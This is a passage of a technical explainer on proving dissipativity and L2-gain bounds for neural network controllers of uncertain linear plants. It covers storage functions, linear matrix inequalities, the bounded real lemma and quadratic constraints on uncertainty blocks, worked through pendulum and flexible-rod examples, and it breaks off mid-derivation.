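# Dissipativity certificates for neural network controllers of uncertain linear plants

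## The control loop and the guarantee sought

A dissipativity certificate is a mathematical proof that a controlled physical system responds to disturbances within a stated limit. The idea belongs to robust control, in which engineers design a controller for a whole set of possible systems because no model of a real machine is exact. Such a proof is harder to get when the controller is a neural network. The network computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions (activation functions), and training adjusts the weights until the controller scores well in simulation. Networks trained this way have swung up a pole on a cart, controlled walking and moved jointed arms. They can also be sensitive to their inputs and behave unexpectedly (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024, *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*), which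 is a safety concern when an arm works next to a person.

### The loop and its signals

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Sensors on the plant produce a measurement y, the controller turns y into a control input u, and u acts on the plant, which changes the next measurement. Plant and controller therefore form a closed loop. Two more signals connect this loop to the outside world. The disturbance d represents influences that nobody chose, such as a gust of wind or an error in a motor's force. The performance output e contains the quantities that the requirement covers, usually errors that should stay small. The output e need not equal y, since an engineer may care about a velocity that no sensor measures.

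To predict how the loop moves, one needs a model of the plant, and the simplest useful kind is a linear time-invariant (LTI) system. Its state x is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes everything the system will do next. In state-space form the model reads

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x and A, B, C and D are constant matrices. For a cart of mass M on a frictionless track, the state holds position and velocity, and u is a horizontal force. Position changes at the rate of the velocity and velocity at the rate u/M, so A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [0; 1/M], with semicolons separating the rows.

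### Splitting off the uncertainty

Few plants are LTI, and fewer still have exactly known equations. The standard remedy is to cut the troublesome part out, put it in a separate block, and keep everything else linear. An inverted pendulum that Junnarkar and colleagues use as a test case shows the cut well. It has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.05 Nms/rad. With x₁ the angle from vertical, x₂ the angular velocity and u a torque, the equations of motion come to roughly

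ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −1.33 x₂ + 19.6 sin(x₁) + 26.7 u.

Only the sine is nonlinear. Call its input v and its output w, so that v = x₁ and w = sin(v). What remains is an LTI system with one extra input, w, and one extra output, v:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −1.33 x₂ + 19.6 w + 26.7 u, v = x₁.

Reconnecting the two pieces gives back the original pendulum exactly. Separating them lets a proof use only a coarse fact about the sine, for instance that its graph lies between two straight lines.

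For a general plant, the same cut produces the model on which the rest of the theory stands. The subscript p marks what belongs to the plant:

ẋp = Ap xp + Bpw wp + Bpd d + Bpu u
vp = Cpv xp + Dpvw wp + Dpvd d + Dpvu u
e = Cpe xp + Dpew wp + Dped d + Dpeu u
y = Cpy xp + Dpyw wp + Dpyd d
wp = Δp(vp)

The first four lines are the LTI part and the last is the uncertainty block Δp. The line for y has no term in u, so the control input affects the measurement only through the state and the uncertainty block. The model must be well-posed, meaning that each combination of initial state, control input and disturbance leads to exactly one solution.

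Junnarkar and colleagues use "uncertainty" for both known nonlinearities, such as the sine function in the pendulum model, and unknown dynamics, because the proof handles both in the same way. Their second test case, which has dynamics that the design model leaves out, is a flexible metal rod one metre long that stands on a cart, with a 0.1 kg mass at the rod's tip. An accurate model needs four state variables, two of them for the bending. The design model treats the rod as rigid, needs only two, and assigns the discrepancy to a block Δp whose output is never more than a tenth the size of its input. The designers chose one tenth so that the resulting set of plants contains the flexible one.

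| Signal | Role in the loop | In the design model of the rod on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| u | control input | horizontal force on the cart |
| y | measurement | position of the cart |
| d | disturbance | unwanted force, added to u |
| e | performance output | position and velocity of the cart |
| vp | input of the uncertainty block | total force, u + d |
| wp | output of the uncertainty block | correction to the rate at which position changes |

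Like the plant, a neural network controller can be split into an LTI part that holds the weights and a block that holds the activation functions. Once the plant and controller are both split this way, the closed loop is one large LTI system connected to blocks, and the analysis uses only coarse facts about those blocks.

### The claim

Stating a limit on a response requires a measure of signal size. The energy of d up to time T is ∫₀ᵀ |d(t)|² dt, where |d(t)|² is the sum of the squared components at time t, and the size of d is the square root of its energy. This energy is seldom in joules. For example, a constant force of 2 N that lasts 3 s has energy 12 and size about 3.5. The space L2 contains the signals whose energy over all time is finite. The larger space L2e contains the signals whose energy is finite up to any finite T, including those outside L2, such as a steady wind that never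 stops.

A typical guarantee, in plain words, is this: whatever the disturbance, and whichever plant in the set is the real one, the energy of the performance output up to any moment is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance up to that moment, plus an allowance that depends only on where the loop started. In symbols, with 𝚫 the set of blocks under consideration,

for all Δp ∈ 𝚫, all x(0), all d ∈ L2e and all T ≥ 0: ∫₀ᵀ |e(t)|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d(t)|² dt + c(x(0)).

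Here x contains the states of the plant and controller, and c is a nonnegative function that is zero when the loop starts at rest. The L2 gain is the smallest γ for which the inequality holds from rest. Dissipativity generalizes this claim by replacing γ²|d|² − |e|² with a function s(d, e), called the supply rate, and c with a storage function V of the state.

### Why simulated trials cannot settle it

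A simulation covers one block Δp, one initial state, one disturbance and one finite stretch of time. If the inequality fails in that run, the claim is false, but a run in which it holds does not show that it holds in others. The pendulum runs of Junnarkar and colleagues last 201 steps of 0.01 s, about two seconds. Even if a disturbance could take only two values and switch only at a step, there would be 2²⁰¹ possible disturbances over those 201 steps, about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

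Testing a random sample of disturbances gives only limited evidence about the rest. A thousand independent runs without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for disturbances drawn from the distribution that the engineer sampled. The claim must hold for every disturbance, regardless of distribution, and the bad cases can lie in a very narrow range. For example, in the lightly damped oscillator ẍ + 0.02ẋ + x = d, a sinusoidal force at 0.1 rad/s produces a motion about as large as the force, and one at 3 rad/s produces a motion an eighth as large. At 1 rad/s the motion grows to fifty times the force, but the ratio exceeds 35 only within about 0.01 rad/s of that frequency, so a test batch could easily miss this peak. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that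 random simulations can be used to investigate stability but "lack formal guarantees".

### The matrix tools

A condition proved for every state holds along every trajectory. Consider the undisturbed system ẋ = Ax and a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Along any trajectory, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. If V is positive and this rate is negative everywhere except the origin, then V and the state both go to zero from any starting point. Checking these conditions doesn't require solving the differential equation. For a mass on a spring with A = [0 1; −2 −3], the choice P = [5 1; 1 1] gives AᵀP + PA = [−4 0; 0 −4], so V falls at the rate 4|x|² along every trajectory.

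A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z, or equivalently if M has no negative eigenvalue. It is positive definite, written M ≻ 0, if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero z. The signs of the entries do not determine either property. For example, [2 1; 1 2] and [1 2; 2 1] both have only positive entries. The first is positive definite because zᵀMz = 2z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + 2z₂² = z₁² + z₂² + (z₁ + z₂)². The second is not even positive semidefinite, since zᵀMz = −2 for z = (1, −1).

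In the spring example P appeared from nowhere. In general a computer has to find it, and the conditions P ≻ 0 and AᵀP + PA ≺ 0 have a form that makes the search tractable. Each is a linear matrix inequality (LMI): a requirement that

F₀ + p₁F₁ + … + pₘFₘ ⪰ 0

(or the strict or reversed version), where the F's are known symmetric matrices and the numbers p₁, …, pₘ are unknown. Here the unknowns are the entries of P. If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of them. The feasible set is therefore convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is best only among its neighbours. Minimising a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs is called a semidefinite program (SDP), and standard software solves SDPs of moderate size reliably.

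All of this depends on the unknowns entering linearly. Squares, products and inverses of unknowns spoil it, and they turn up as soon as an engineer wants to choose the controller along with P. One device, the Schur complement, removes many of them. For a 2×2 matrix with c > 0, completing the square gives

az₁² + 2bz₁z₂ + cz₂² = c(z₂ + (b/c)z₁)² + (a − b²/c)z₁².

The first term on the right is never negative, and a suitable z₂ makes it zero. Hence [a b; b c] ⪰ 0 exactly when a − b²/c ≥ 0. When c = 1, the condition a ≥ b², which is quadratic in the unknown b, is therefore equivalent to [a b; b 1] ⪰ 0, which is an LMI in a and b. For example, with a = 5, the value b = 2 satisfies both conditions (5 − 4 = 1) and b = 3 satisfies neither (5 − 9 = −4).

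The same rule holds for block matrices. If R ≻ 0, then [Q S; Sᵀ R] ⪰ 0 exactly when Q − SR⁻¹Sᵀ ⪰ 0. Yin and colleagues use it to keep the input of a neuron within a permitted distance r of its resting value. Their condition, WP⁻¹Wᵀ ≤ r², where W is the row of weights that feeds the neuron, contains the inverse of the unknown P. The Schur complement turns it into an equivalent LMI, [r² W; Wᵀ P] ⪰ 0, which contains P itself. The resulting matrix is larger, but the change is usually worthwhile.

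### Origins

The spring argument is Lyapunov's, from about 1890, and Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, count his condition AᵀP + PA ≺ 0 as the first LMI in the field. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied his method to control systems with a nonlinear actuator and worked out the conditions by hand for systems of second or third order. Lyapunov's theory deals with closed systems, on which the environment has no influence. In 1972 Jan Willems extended it to open systems with his theory of dissipative systems, in which the increase in a stored quantity can never exceed what the environment supplies. For a linear system with a quadratic supply rate, the search for a storage function becomes an LMI, and Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, credits this problem with bringing LMIs to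 the centre of the field. Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed efficient interior-point methods for LMI problems in 1988, and by 1994 Boyd and colleagues regarded a long list of control problems "as solved", in the sense that a computer could find the answer. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, then gave the field a common way to describe the uncertainty block, using integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which are inequalities that tie the block's output to its input over time. They stated their main theorem in terms of frequencies, and in 2010 Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, recast the analysis in terms of Willems's theory.

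As early as 1996, Kuntanapreeda and Fullmer published a training rule for neural network controllers with a stability guarantee, and in 1999 Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor derived a matrix inequality for the dissipativity of recurrent networks. In 2005 Khlaeo-om and Kuntanapreeda added an uncertain plant in *A Stability Condition for Neural Network Control of Uncertain Systems*. Their model is ẋ = (A₀ + α₁A₁)x + B₀u, where α₁ is unknown except for a bound on its magnitude, and the controller is a network with one hidden layer of tanh functions that reads the full state. They proved stability near the equilibrium with a function xᵀPx and imposed the condition during training, so training produced P along with the weights. Their example was a Van der Pol oscillator with one parameter anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, controlled by a network with four hidden neurons. The result includes no disturbance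 or performance output, so it covers only a small part of the claim above.

The main recent line of work starts with Yin and colleagues in 2020. They took an already trained network, possibly with many layers, and used an SDP to compute a region of initial states from which the loop provably returns to equilibrium, for LTI plants and for plants with an uncertainty block. Others soon built such conditions into training. According to Junnarkar and colleagues, Gu and colleagues did this in 2022 for uncertain plants but only for stability, and Wang and colleagues handled disturbances in 2023 but only for LTI plants. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler combined the two in 2024, using a general quadratic supply rate as the requirement, an uncertain plant, and a controller with internal memory whose only input is y.

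## The requirement as a supply rate and a storage function

Dissipativity turns the gain bound, a claim about whole trajectories, into a condition on single points of the state space. Write the closed loop as ẋ = f(x, d), e = g(x, d). The loop is dissipative with respect to a supply rate s(d, e) if some function V of the state, nowhere negative, satisfies

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d(t), e(t)) dt

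on every trajectory and for every T ≥ 0. This is the dissipation inequality, and V is the storage function.

The names come from physics. In Willems's running example, an electrical circuit, s is the power entering through the terminals and V is the energy stored in the capacitor and the inductor. The resistors turn the rest into heat, so the stored energy never rises by more than the circuit received. In a controller certificate, neither function has to represent a physical quantity. The engineer picks s to express the requirement, and the proof consists of finding a V that fits s.

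If V is differentiable, dividing the inequality by T and letting T shrink to zero gives

∇V(x)·f(x, d) ≤ s(d, g(x, d)) for all x and d,

and integrating this over time gives back the original. van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, calls it the differential dissipation inequality. As with Lyapunov's condition, checking it doesn't require solving the differential equation.

### Quadratic supply, quadratic storage

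The certificates for neural network controllers use quadratic functions for both:

s(d, e) = [d; e]ᵀ X [d; e], V(x) = xᵀPx,

with a symmetric supply matrix X = [Xdd Xde; Xdeᵀ Xee] and P ⪰ 0. For an LTI loop ẋ = Ax + Bd, e = Cx + Dd, both sides of the differential inequality are then quadratic in x and d, and the inequality holds at every point exactly when

[AᵀP + PA  PB; BᵀP  0] − [0 I; C D]ᵀ X [0 I; C D] ⪯ 0.

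The matrix [0 I; C D] turns the pair (x, d) into the pair (d, e). For a fixed X the condition is an LMI in P. Junnarkar and colleagues single out three supply rates:

| Supply rate s(d, e) | Xdd | Xde | Xee | What a storage function proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ²\|d\|² − \|e\|² | γ²I | 0 | −I | L2 gain of at most γ |
| dᵀe | 0 | ½I | 0 | passivity |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stability, if also P ≻ 0 |

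For the gain, put the first supply rate into the dissipation inequality and move the output term to the left:

∫₀ᵀ |e|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt + V(x(0)) − V(x(T)).

V(x(T)) is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. This gives the gain guarantee with the allowance c(x(0)) = x(0)ᵀPx(0), which limits the output that a loop can produce from its initial state alone. (Van der Schaft puts a factor of ½ in front of the supply rate, so his allowance is 2V(x(0)).) The guarantee limits the energy of e, not its peak value.

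### A gain bound by hand

Take a plant with one state, ẋ = x + u + d, and let the performance output be that state, e = x. Without control the state doubles about every 0.7 time units. The controller u = −3x changes the loop to ẋ = −2x + d. With V = px²,

V̇ = 2px(−2x + d) = −4px² + 2pxd.

The requirement V̇ ≤ γ²d² − x² then reads (1 − 4p)x² + 2pxd − γ²d² ≤ 0 for all x and d, or

[1 − 4p  p; p  −γ²] ⪯ 0.

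A symmetric 2×2 matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when neither diagonal entry is positive and the determinant is not negative. Here that means p ≥ ¼ and γ²(4p − 1) ≥ p². The second condition rules out p = ¼, so p > ¼ and the smallest γ² for a given p is p²/(4p − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 4p² − 2p = 0, whose only root above ¼ is p = 0.5. At this value γ² = 0.25, so the certified gain is γ = 0.5. For larger systems, an SDP solver does this minimisation. It solves for γ² because the matrix is linear in p and γ², and the engineer then takes the square root.

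The loop really does have this gain. At p = γ = 0.5 the inequality holds with a remainder that one can read off:

V̇ = γ²d² − x² − (x − d/2)².

The last term, the dissipation, is zero when x = d/2, the value towards which a constant disturbance d drives the state. If the loop starts at rest and d = 1 from then on, the ratio of the size of e to the size of d is 0.481 after 10 time units and 0.498 after 100. The ratio approaches 0.5 without reaching it, so the bound would fail for any γ below 0.5. The allowance for the initial state is less tight. With x(0) = 1 and no disturbance, the output has energy 0.25, while the certificate allows 0.5.

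The condition p ≥ 0 is easy to overlook, but without it the matrix inequality can hold for an unstable plant. For the unstable plant without a controller, ẋ = x + d, the same steps give [1 + 2p  p; p  −γ²] ⪯ 0, which holds for p = −1 and γ = 1. A negative V can decrease without bound as the state grows, so the step that dropped V(x(T)) fails.

At γ = 0.5 only p = 0.5 works, but a looser requirement leaves room. At γ = 1 every p between 0.268 and 3.73 gives a valid storage function. Van der Schaft shows that the storage functions of any dissipative system form a convex set, and the smallest of them has a direct meaning. Define the available storage at x as the most that a disturbance can extract from the loop when it starts there:

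Va(x) = sup −∫₀ᵀ s(d, e) dt, over all d and all T ≥ 0.

The system is dissipative exactly when the available storage Va is finite at every state, and Va is then itself a storage function. In the example with γ = 1 and x(0) = 1, the loop yields 0.25 with zero disturbance. The disturbance that extracts the most, d = 0.268x, raises the yield to 0.268, which is the lower end of the range for p.

### Passivity, and why only ratios matter

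The supply rate dᵀe requires d and e to have the same number of components. With this supply rate, the dissipation inequality gives ∫₀ᵀ dᵀe dt ≥ −V(x(0)). If d is a force on a machine and e is the velocity at the point where the force acts, dᵀe is the power flowing in. A passive machine never returns more energy than it has received plus what it stored at the start.

This is useful for a machine that touches things, such as van der Schaft's example of a robot in contact with its environment. Suppose the object that the robot pushes is also passive. It moves with velocity e and receives the reaction force −d, so its storage function grows no faster than −dᵀe. Adding the two inequalities cancels the supply rates, so the sum of the two storage functions cannot grow. The engineer doesn't need a model of the object as long as it is known to be passive.

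Passivity doesn't limit the size of the output, however. The integrator ẋ = d, e = x is passive with V = ½x², yet a constant disturbance makes e grow forever. A slightly stricter supply rate, dᵀe − ε|e|² with ε > 0, repairs this. Because dᵀe is at most |d|²/(2ε) + ε|e|²/2, it follows that

V̇ ≤ |d|²/(2ε) − ε|e|²/2.

Multiplying by 2/ε turns the right-hand side into |d|²/ε² − |e|², so the L2 gain is at most 1/ε, with (2/ε)V as the storage function. The loop ẋ = −2x + d with V = ½x² has V̇ = dx − 2x², so ε = 2 and the gain bound is again 0.5.

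Multiplying by 2/ε is valid because scaling both V and s by a positive factor c multiplies both sides of the dissipation inequality by c. The pair (cP, cX) therefore satisfies the matrix inequality exactly when (P, X) does, and both pairs describe the same behaviour of the loop. The allowance for the initial state is also unchanged after dividing by c. An engineer can thus fix one coefficient of s for convenience, as in the gain supply rate, where the coefficient of |e|² is −1. Scaling V alone can change the certified gain. In the example, doubling p to 1 while keeping the coefficient of |e|² gives γ² = 1/3, which worsens the certified gain to 0.577.

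### Stability and convergence

With s = 0 the dissipation inequality becomes V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)), and V is a Lyapunov function. The stability test must also set d = 0, which removes the column for d from the LMI. If that column stayed while X = 0, the lower right block would be zero. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero diagonal block also has zeros in the rest of that block's row and column, so PB would have to be zero. Since P ≻ 0, this is possible only if B = 0.

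Stability means that a state which starts near the equilibrium remains near it. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. If a > 0, then

a|x(T)|² ≤ V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ b|x(0)|²,

so the state never exceeds √(b/a) times its initial size. If a = 0 the argument fails, and so can the conclusion. The matrix P = 0 satisfies V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) for every system, including those that blow up. A gain certificate can have the same gap. Add to the loop ẋ = −2x + d a second state with ẋ₂ = x₂, which the disturbance does not affect and the output does not contain. Then P = [0.5 0; 0 0] still proves a gain of 0.5, correctly, while x₂ grows exponentially. Junnarkar and colleagues accordingly ask only for P ⪰ 0 in their basic dissipativity condition and add P ≻ 0 when the aim is stability. Observability can take the place of this extra condition. Van der Schaft shows that if zero input and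 zero output together force the state to be zero, then any storage function for the gain supply rate that is zero at the origin is positive everywhere else.

Whether dissipativity implies stability also depends on the supply rate. For example, s = |e|² lets V grow faster when the output is larger, so the unstable system ẋ = x with e = x is dissipative, since V = ½x² gives V̇ = x² = s. Concluding stability from a general quadratic supply rate requires s(0, e) ≤ 0 for every e, which means Xee ⪯ 0. *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance* (Kristović, Jokić and Lazar, 2025) includes this condition, together with P ≻ 0, in its test for LTI systems. The gain and passivity supply rates both satisfy Xee ⪯ 0.

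Even with P ≻ 0, a non-strict inequality doesn't show that the state returns to the equilibrium. A frictionless oscillator, ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁, has V̇ = 0 for V = x₁² + x₂², so it is stable but oscillates forever. The strict inequality AᵀP + PA ≺ 0, which held in the spring example, excludes such cases. Junnarkar and colleagues use a non-strict condition, so with s = 0 it proves stability but not convergence.

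Convergence can still follow from a non-strict inequality if one knows more about the loop. If the oscillator has friction, so that ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂, then V̇ = −2x₂², which is zero whenever the velocity x₂ is zero, even at a displaced position x₁ ≠ 0. But the mass cannot stay there, because the spring accelerates it and V starts to fall again. LaSalle's invariance principle generalizes this argument. For the gain supply rate with d = 0, V falls at a rate of at least |e|². If V is positive away from the origin and the state must go to zero whenever d and e both remain zero, a property called zero-state detectability, then van der Schaft's theorem gives convergence.

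### The bounded real lemma

In the worked example the smallest γ that the LMI allowed was the true gain. For LTI systems this holds generally, and the theorem that establishes it is the bounded real lemma. Ball, ter Horst and Kurula (2021), in *The Infinite-Dimensional Standard and Strict Bounded Real Lemmas in Continuous Time*, give its classical form for a gain of 1, and rescaling the output extends it to any γ > 0. Suppose the LTI system is controllable, meaning that some input can steer the state from any value to any other, and observable, meaning that without input only the zero state produces zero output. Then its L2 gain is at most γ if and only if some P ≻ 0 satisfies

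[AᵀP + PA + CᵀC  PB + CᵀD; BᵀP + DᵀC  DᵀD − γ²I] ⪯ 0.

A strict version assumes that every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, instead of controllability and observability. The gain is then strictly below γ if and only if some P ≻ 0 satisfies the same inequality with ≺.

The calculation above shows that the LMI implies the gain bound. The converse is less obvious because it requires deriving a function of the state from a statement about inputs and outputs. The available storage Va is such a function. Suppose the gain bound holds from rest, and let a disturbance steer the loop from rest to a state x and then extract as much as possible. The total supply over the whole trajectory cannot be negative, so the disturbance cannot extract more after reaching x than was supplied on the way there. Hence Va(x) is finite and Va is a storage function. For a linear system with a quadratic supply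 rate, computing Va is an optimal control problem with a quadratic cost, and its solution is a quadratic function of x. Willems states the result without reference to gain, as the equivalence that such a system has a storage function if and only if it has a quadratic one.

The system ẋ = x, e = x, with a disturbance that does not affect the state, shows why the conditions are needed. From rest, the output is zero, so the gain is zero. But if x(0) = 1, the output has infinite energy, which no finite V(1) can bound. The argument fails at its first step because no disturbance can steer the system from rest to x = 1.

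For an LTI system, the L2 gain equals the largest amplification of any sinusoidal disturbance. An SDP that minimises γ² subject to the LMI therefore finds the narrow resonance of the earlier oscillator, ẍ + 0.02ẋ + x = d, without testing individual frequencies. The resulting γ is just above 50.

### What a nonlinear block changes

Most of this reasoning survives when the loop contains a sine or a neuron. Van der Schaft's theorem about the available storage covers nonlinear systems, so a gain bound still implies a storage function for every loop that disturbances can steer from rest to any state. But the optimal control problem no longer has a quadratic solution in general. Consider

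ẋ = −(x + x³) + d, e = x + x³.

The storage function V = x² + ½x⁴ gives V̇ = 2e(d − e) = d² − e² − (d − e)² ≤ d² − e², so the gain is at most 1. No quadratic storage function V = px² proves any finite gain for this system, although its true gain is 1. When d = 0, V̇ = −2pxe, and the requirement V̇ ≤ −e² reduces to 1 + x² ≤ 2p for x ≠ 0. This fails for every p once |x| is large enough, and raising γ doesn't help because d = 0.

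A second loss comes from describing the blocks only by coarse facts. A single P has to work for every block that shares those facts, including many that are not in the loop. If no P can be found for an LTI system with the properties in the lemma, the gain exceeds γ. For a loop with a neural network, the same failure could mean that the controller is bad, the facts about the blocks were too coarse, or V needed another shape. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) addresses the last possibility by giving V its own neural network factor.

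### Discrete time

A controller on a computer acts in steps, and many certificates are written for models of the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bd(k), e(k) = Cx(k) + Dd(k). The differential inequality becomes a condition on one step,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ s(d(k), e(k)),

and adding it up over k = 0, …, K − 1 gives V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ Σ s(d(k), e(k)). For the gain supply rate and V = xᵀPx this amounts to

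[AᵀPA − P + CᵀC  AᵀPB + CᵀD; BᵀPA + DᵀC  BᵀPB + DᵀD − γ²I] ⪯ 0.

*Standard versus Bounded Real Lemma with infinite-dimensional state space II* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2018) states both versions of the bounded real lemma for this form. In the strict version, the eigenvalues of A must now lie inside the unit circle. The LMI is still linear in P, but A and B appear on both sides of P. If the controller is also unknown, A and B depend on it, and the Schur complement is needed to remove the resulting quadratic terms.

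The loop ẋ = −2x + d, advanced in steps of 0.1 time units by the simplest approximation, becomes x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.1d(k). With e = x and V = px² the condition is

[1 − 0.36p  0.08p; 0.08p  0.01p − γ²] ⪯ 0.

The smallest feasible γ is again 0.5, now at p = 5. The value of p is ten times larger because the sum counts the supply at each step in full, whereas the integral would weight it by the step length of 0.1. Multiplying s by 0.1 restores that weight and scales V by the same factor, which returns p to 0.5.

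## Quadratic constraints for the plant's uncertainty and the network's activation functions

For a block such as a sine, a bending rod or a layer of neurons, the coarse fact that the proof uses is a quadratic inequality. The block's input v and output w always satisfy

[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≥ 0,

where M is a known symmetric matrix. The proof treats w as an arbitrary signal subject to this inequality, so its conclusion holds for every block that satisfies it.

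For example, let ẋ = −2x + w, where w comes from an unknown block with |w| ≤ |x|. With V = x²,

V̇ = −4x² + 2xw = −2x² − (x² − w²) − (x − w)².

The bound on w makes x² − w² nonnegative, so V̇ ≤ −2x² and the state goes to zero for every such block. The constraint is quadratic so that it fits into one matrix with V̇ and the supply rate, which are also quadratic. In general, the proof multiplies the constraint by a nonnegative weight, called its multiplier, which the solver can choose, but a weight of 1 is enough here.

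### Norm bounds and sector bounds

Suppose the engineer knows only that the block's output is never larger than δ times its input, |w| ≤ δ|v|. Squaring both sides gives δ²|v|² − |w|² ≥ 0, so

M = [δ²I 0; 0 −I].

If an uncertain plant coefficient equals 2 + θ with |θ| ≤ 0.1, the 2 stays in the LTI part and the block w = θv satisfies the norm bound with δ = 0.1, even if θ changes over time.

Norm bounds can also describe an actuator that responds too strongly, too weakly or too late. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) places a block of gain below α at the plant's input. In the symmetric version of the model, a block equal to a constant θ multiplies the control input by (1 + θ/2)/(1 − θ/2). With α = 2/3, this factor can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2. If each of several control inputs has its own block, each block's inequality can have its own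 weight, which gives M = [α²Λp 0; 0 −Λp], where Λp is a nonnegative diagonal matrix. A single block that mixes the components permits only one common weight, because the bound need not hold for each component. For example, w = (v₂, v₁) satisfies |w| ≤ |v|, but |w₁| ≤ |v₁| fails whenever |v₂| > |v₁|.

A norm bound places no condition on the sign of w. For a scalar function, a sector bound does. A function lies in the sector [a, b] if its graph lies between the lines w = av and w = bv, which means that (w − av)(bv − w) ≥ 0. For the sector [0, 1] this reads w(v − w) ≥ 0, or, after doubling,

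2vw − 2w² ≥ 0, with M = [0 1; 1 −2].

The sine lies in this sector for angles in [−π, π]. Between 0 and π, w = sin(v) is nonnegative and at most v, so both factors of w(v − w) are nonnegative. Between −π and 0, both factors are nonpositive, so the product is still nonnegative. Junnarkar and colleagues use this M for their pendulum. The constraint can fail outside this range. At v = 4 rad, for example, the sine is −0.757 and w(v − w) is about −3.6. A proof that uses the constraint is therefore valid only while the angle stays within ±π.

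The inequality describes many more plants than the real pendulum. At v = 1 the sine is 0.84, but the constraint allows any w from 0 to 1. Gravity contributes 19.6 sin(x₁) to the pendulum's angular acceleration, and a controller certified with the sector bound must work for any contribution between 0 and 19.6x₁, even one that jumps between these extremes during a swing. The norm bound |w| ≤ |v| holds for the sine at every angle, but it describes a still larger set that includes a pendulum with gravity reversed. The sector [0, 1] is itself a norm bound with δ = ½ on the deviation w′ = w − v/2, because w(v − w) = v²/4 − w′².

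### Blocks with memory

A sine or an uncertain coefficient satisfies its inequality at every instant. A vibration that the model leaves out does not. When the force on the flexible rod stops, v is zero but the rod is still bending, so w is not zero and |w| ≤ 0.1|v| fails. The bound still holds for energy. As a simple substitute for the rod, take the lag ẇ = −w + 0.1v, starting from w = 0. Since 0.2vw ≤ 0.01v² + w²,

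d(w²)/dt = −2w² + 0.2vw ≤ 0.01v² − w²,

and integrating gives ∫₀ᵀ (0.01v² − w²) dt ≥ w(T)² ≥ 0. This is a dissipation inequality for the block alone, with w² as its storage function. The start from rest is essential. If w(0) = 1 and v = 0, the integral is negative from the beginning, so the constraint does not cover vibration that is already present at time zero.

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a quadratic inequality that holds after integration over time. It is static if it uses v and w directly and dynamic if it uses filtered versions of them.

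| Constraint | What must hold for every input v | Typical block |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise quadratic constraint | [v; w]ᵀM[v; w] ≥ 0 at every moment | sine, tanh, uncertain coefficient |
| Static IQC | ∫₀ᵀ [v; w]ᵀM[v; w] dt ≥ 0 for every T | dynamics with a bounded L2 gain |
| Dynamic IQC | ∫₀ᵀ zᵀMz dt ≥ 0 for every T, where z is the output of a filter driven by v and w | dynamics with a bound that varies with frequency |

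Every pointwise constraint is also a static IQC, since the integral of a nonnegative quantity is nonnegative. For the rod, Junnarkar and colleagues use M = 5[0.01 0; 0 −1]. They fixed the multiplier 5 in advance, and it affects which controllers pass the test but does not change the set of plants.

The filter in a dynamic IQC is a stable LTI system that starts at rest:

ψ̇ = Aψ ψ + Bψv v + Bψw w, z = Cψ ψ + Dψv v + Dψw w, ψ(0) = 0.

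The filter is useful for an actuator with a short lag, for example. Suppose the force equals the command v in the design model, but the real force follows v with a time constant of at most 0.01 s. The error w is then at most 1% of the command at 1 rad/s but can reach 71% at 100 rad/s, and it approaches 100% at higher frequencies. A static norm bound has to cover the worst frequency, so δ = 1. This bound also allows w = −v, which means that the actuator produces no force, and no controller can stabilise an unstable plant that way.

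The filter ψ̇ = −100ψ + v with output z₁ = v − 99ψ passes 1% of a constant signal and nearly all of a very fast one. The constraint ∫₀ᵀ (z₁² − w²) dt ≥ 0 holds for every lag in question and excludes the dead actuator. The filter is part of the proof and does not need to exist in the machine. The proof includes it in the plant model so that the remaining block satisfies a static IQC.

A filter can also encode that a block is linear and time-invariant (LTI). For an LTI block with one input and one output, filtering the input has the same effect as filtering the output, so the filtered signals satisfy the same norm bound as the original ones for any filter. A nonlinear or time-varying block generally lacks this property, so adding these constraints shrinks the set of plants covered. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar et al.) omits them to keep the computation simple,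 so its guarantee also covers nonlinear and time-varying errors.

### Why the inequality must hold at every finite time

When the matrix condition holds, integrating it along a trajectory gives

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) + λ ∫₀ᵀ zᵀMz dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d, e) dt,

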